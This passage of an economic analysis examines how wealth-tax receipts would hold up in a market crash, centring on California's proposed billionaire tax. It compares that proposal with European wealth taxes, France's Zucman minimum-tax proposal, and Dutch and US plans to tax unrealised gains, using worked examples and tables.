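The Hoover Institution calculated that the tax would raise $40 billion at best. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an analysis by the newsletter libertylensecon, explains part of the drop from $100 billion. Excluding six billionaires who announced that they were leaving, three more who did not live in California, and residential property lowers the estimate to $67.5 billion. Studies of European wealth taxes suggest that nearly twice as much wealth would leave as the public announcements showed.

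The six departures removed $536 billion from the tax base, worth almost $27 billion in tax. Most of that wealth belonged to Page and Brin, so much of the dispute is about whether the two men had legally left California by 1 January 2026. The measure's supporters said the 77 days between its filing and the residency date were too few for anyone to cut their ties with the state. The courts would have had to decide, and neither side's revenue figure is much use without that answer.

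The other disagreement is about income tax. The Hoover Institution argues that billionaires who leave stop paying it for good, and that the state would end up at least $25 billion worse off. If the wealth tax raised $40 billion, that would imply future losses with a present value of at least $65 billion. A separate Hoover paper, which Newsweek also cites, estimates that the tax would raise about $30 billion and leave the state with a net loss of $38.9 billion.

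The size of these losses depends heavily on the method. If lost tax grows every year forever, its value today is the first year's loss divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. The LAO thought the loss would probably be less than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion:

With a gap of 2 points: $1 billion ÷ 0.02 = $50 billion

With a gap of 4 points: $1 billion ÷ 0.04 = $25 billion

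If the tax raises $40 billion, the state loses money overall in the first case and gains in the second. The higher estimates also depend on a much larger yearly loss. *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, published by the taxpayers' lobby group CalTax, reports a study by Jared Walczak that puts the loss above $3.5 billion a year. Boll and colleagues estimate that all of California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. Walczak includes sales tax and some indirect effects, but his number still looks too high unless billionaires pay far more than Boll and colleagues estimate.

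Whether people leave also depends on whether they expect another tax. Alan Auerbach, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNBC that nothing in the measure would prevent a repeat. Darien Shanske, a law professor who helped draft it, replied that voters would have to approve any further tax. The union behind the measure has said it may return to the ballot with a billionaire tax in 2028 (Backus 2026, *California Prop 40 results*). Proposition 42, on the same ballot, would amend the state constitution to ban new taxes on financial assets. It was ahead by 51.7 to 48.3 percent on 9 November, with votes still to count.

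A crash would have had little direct effect on the rest of the budget through this tax, because the money would have gone into a separate fund, outside the General Fund and the school formula. Lawmakers could have spent at most $25 billion of it a year. The danger was that they would use one-time money for health coverage that people need every year.

### A tax every year

A yearly wealth tax gives a government a new valuation every December, so receipts follow prices down and back up. Take a tax of 2 percent on wealth above $1 billion, and two people with fortunes of $20 billion and $1.5 billion:

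2% × $19 billion + 2% × $0.5 billion = $380 million + $10 million = $390 million

If both fortunes halve, to $10 billion and $750 million, the first person owes $180 million and the second owes nothing. A 50 percent fall in prices has cut receipts by 54 percent.

The threshold works like the cost basis of a share, so the tax falls by a larger percentage than the fortune does.

| Fortune | Tax | Tax after a 20% fall | Tax after a 50% fall |
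|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $10 million | $4 million (−60%) | $0 |
| $5 billion | $80 million | $60 million (−25%) | $30 million (−63%) |
| $20 billion | $380 million | $300 million (−21%) | $180 million (−53%) |
| $200 billion | $3,980 million | $3,180 million (−20%) | $1,980 million (−50%) |

The effect is strong for small billionaires and almost disappears for the largest, who hold most of the money. We can apply the same tax to Boll and colleagues' figures for California, before anyone moves or hides anything:

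2% × ($2,300 billion − 250 × $1 billion) = $41 billion a year

After a 30 percent fall: 2% × ($1,610 billion − $250 billion) = $27 billion

A 30 percent crash would cut receipts by about a third. The fall would be slightly smaller in practice, because people whose wealth drops below $1 billion would pay nothing, not a negative amount. Receipts from California's tax on realised gains fell 70 percent after 2000, when the S&P 500's yearly average also fell by 30 percent.

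Receipts from a yearly wealth tax are steadier than those from a capital-gains tax, mainly because owners can't postpone the tax by refusing to sell or reduce it with past losses. They should also recover sooner after a crash, since share prices regained their 2007 peak about five years before realised gains did.

Receipts from a wealth tax are only as steady as the shares its taxpayers own. Technology accounts for 73 percent of California billionaires' wealth, and the Nasdaq fell 78 percent after 2000. If their fortunes fell that far, receipts would fall at least as much. The tax would also depend on very few people. If Zuckerberg alone left, California would lose about $4.4 billion a year, more than a tenth of the total.

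### Countries that already tax wealth

Receipts from European wealth taxes have held up quite well when markets fell, but those taxes cover a much broader group of people and assets. France had a yearly wealth tax until 2017, based on values on 1 January. The main Paris share index fell about 43 percent during 2008, while receipts fell about 15 percent, from roughly €4.2 billion in 2008 to €3.6 billion in 2009, and passed their 2008 level in 2010. Property made up much of the tax base, and owners who ran their own companies generally paid nothing on their shares in them.

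Norway taxes net wealth above a little under $200,000 at about 1 percent. Some of its rules help keep receipts steady whatever markets do. Most homes count at a quarter of their market value, and shares in private companies count at the tax value of the company's assets, which leaves out most of what investors pay for in a boom. The Oslo market fell by more than half in 2008, yet the tax still raised roughly half a percent of economic output.

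Politicians helped, though. In 2007 the tax counted shares at 85 percent of their value, and in 2008 at 100 percent. For a holding that fell 54 percent:

100 × 85% = 85 before the fall

46 × 100% = 46 after it

The taxable value fell by 46 percent instead of 54 percent. Norway has changed this discount many times since, so its receipts are a poor guide to the effect of prices alone.

Swiss cantons tax wealth, most of them from a fairly low threshold, and receipts stayed at around 1 percent of economic output through the financial crisis. The tax reaches a large part of the middle class and covers houses and bank deposits as well as shares. Zurich once valued start-ups at the price of their latest funding round, and founders complained that they owed tax on money they did not have. In 2016 the canton changed its rules to value a young company by its assets until it has representative results.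 This protects both the founder and the canton from a crash in start-up prices, but the canton collects almost nothing on start-ups in a boom.

Spain's receipts don't show the effect of a crash alone, because the government in effect abolished the wealth tax in the middle of the crash. Almost a million people paid about €2.1 billion for 2007. Parliament then gave everyone a 100 percent credit from 2008, and brought the tax back for 2011 when the government needed money. By then the threshold was €700,000 and the Madrid region had kept the credit, so the tax raised less than half as much as it had for 2007.

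Two Spanish rules would affect receipts in an AI crash. Spain values listed shares at their average price over the last three months of the year, so a brief spike or a collapse in the last week of December hardly changes the bill. Spain also caps a person's combined income and wealth tax at 60 percent of taxable income, though everyone must pay at least a fifth of the wealth tax they would otherwise owe. The cap makes the tax easier to pay in a bad year, but a crash that cuts dividends can reduce receipts twice, by lowering the value of the shares and by lowering the cap.

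A tax on billionaires alone would not cover the houses and savings accounts that steadied these receipts. The European record is therefore better evidence about taxes on the wealthier half of a population than about Proposition 40.

### France's proposed minimum tax

The French left wants a minimum tax of 2 percent a year on fortunes above €100 million, based on a proposal by the economist Gabriel Zucman, one of Boll's co-authors. Both houses of parliament rejected it again in the debate on the 2027 budget. The National Assembly voted it down on 16 October 2026 (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026), and the right and centre majority in the Senate opposed it on 24 November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026). In early November the Assembly also unanimously rejected the budget text itself (Euronews, *Budget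 2027 : l'Assemblée nationale rejette le texte à l'unanimité*, 2026).

Under a minimum tax, people pay only the difference between 2 percent of their wealth and the taxes they have already paid. Suppose someone has €1 billion and pays €5 million in other taxes. The minimum is €20 million, so the top-up is €15 million. If the fortune halves, the minimum falls to €10 million:

Other taxes stay at €5 million: top-up of €5 million

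Other taxes fall to €2 million: top-up of €8 million

The top-up falls by two-thirds in the first case and by about half in the second. In both cases the person pays €10 million in total, so the minimum tax partly makes up for the income tax lost in a crash. A government that looked only at the top-up would misjudge how stable the whole system was.

The French debate also involved Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI model developer Mistral. In 2025 he said that he could not afford the tax because his wealth was in a company that nobody could easily sell. Zucman suggested that such owners could pay in shares. A founder with a €1 billion stake would then hand over 2 percent of it. If the company's value halved a month later, the state would own shares worth €10 million instead of €20 million, and the founder would owe nothing more. Payment in shares, like California's deferral account, moves the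 loss from the taxpayer to the government.

### Taxing gains before anyone sells

The Netherlands plans to tax the yearly rise in the value of people's investments, rather than their total value. At present it taxes an assumed return. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the state was breaching people's rights by taxing returns they had not made, and it later ruled that taxpayers can choose to be taxed on their actual return if it is lower. Investors who lose money can now pay nothing, but they can't use the loss to reduce their tax in later years.

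The bill that the lower house passed in February 2026 would tax actual returns at 36 percent from 2028, including unrealised gains on shares and bonds. It would tax gains on property and on shares in young, innovative companies only on sale, which avoids most of the start-up problem. The first €1,800 of return each year would be tax-free. Investors could carry losses of more than €500 forward indefinitely, but would get no refund of earlier tax. The finance minister soon said that the bill needed changes, and the governing parties want to move eventually to taxing realised gains.

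Consider an investor with €100,000 of shares that rise 30 percent and then fall 30 percent, and who pays the tax from other savings:

First year: (€30,000 − €1,800) × 36% = €10,152 of tax

Second year: €130,000 falls to €91,000, a loss of €39,000 and no tax

The investor has lost €9,000 over two years and paid more than €10,000 in tax. The investor can carry forward a loss of €38,500 to offset later gains, which would save almost €14,000 in tax if those gains come. An investor who sells up and buys a house may never use that loss.

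American proposals have been more generous. Senator Ron Wyden's 2021 plan for billionaires would have taxed gains on listed shares every year and let owners use a loss to reclaim tax paid on gains in the three previous years. How a tax treats losses makes a great difference to a treasury. Suppose a group of investors own $100 billion of shares for which they paid $50 billion. The price rises, crashes and partly recovers. In the table, the wealth tax is 2 percent with no threshold, and the other taxes are 24 percent. The capital-gains figures are based on the investors selling a twentieth of their holding each year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

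| Year | Value of the shares | Wealth tax | Capital-gains tax | Tax on unrealised gains, losses carried forward | Tax on unrealised gains, earlier tax refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −7.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 8.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The shares gained $20 billion over the four years, and 24 percent of that is $4.8 billion. Only the version with refunds has collected that amount by the end of year 4. With losses carried forward, the government has collected $2.4 billion more than that, and the investors still have $10 billion of unused losses.

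Revenue from both versions is far more volatile than revenue from the wealth tax. The government collects $7.2 billion at the top of the boom, and in the crash it either collects nothing or pays it all back, depending on the version. The US Treasury could borrow to pay the refunds, but California could safely promise them only if it kept the boom-year money in reserve.
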